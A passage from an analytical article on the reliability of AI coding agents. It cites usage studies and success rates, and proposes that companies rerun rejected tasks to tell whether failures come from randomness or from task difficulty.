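Outside the AI companies, people seem to hand less work over to AI. A Google study of 15 million anonymised interactions with its AI products found use "overwhelmingly collaborative in nature", with little automation of whole tasks, according to LeadDev, a publication for software managers. In the DORA survey, 90 percent of respondents used AI at work, and 30 percent had little or no trust in the code it generated.

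None of these figures separates run-to-run randomness from differences between tasks. When a developer corrects an agent's code, the record shows one intervention whether the agent would have succeeded on a second run or failed every time. Some interventions may not be responses to failure, since a researcher might be adding a requirement they forgot to mention or steering the agent out of habit.

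The closest thing to evidence is OpenAI's November figures, which Udinmwen reports as 79 percent success on checks of training runs and 25 percent on complex coding for inference. If the two kinds of work were equally common, this difference alone would give an intraclass correlation of about 0.29 across the pooled tasks. That is a lower bound, because tasks within each kind probably differ too. But the figures mix tasks of different lengths, and they don't show whether the 75 percent of coding tasks that failed would fail again.

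Companies could find out which kind of agent they have by rerunning a sample of tasks whose results were rejected, with the same instructions and no feedback. If the example company reran 20 of these tasks, the random agent would get about ten right, the mixed agent three or four, and the split agent none. Checking all 20 new results would take only five hours.
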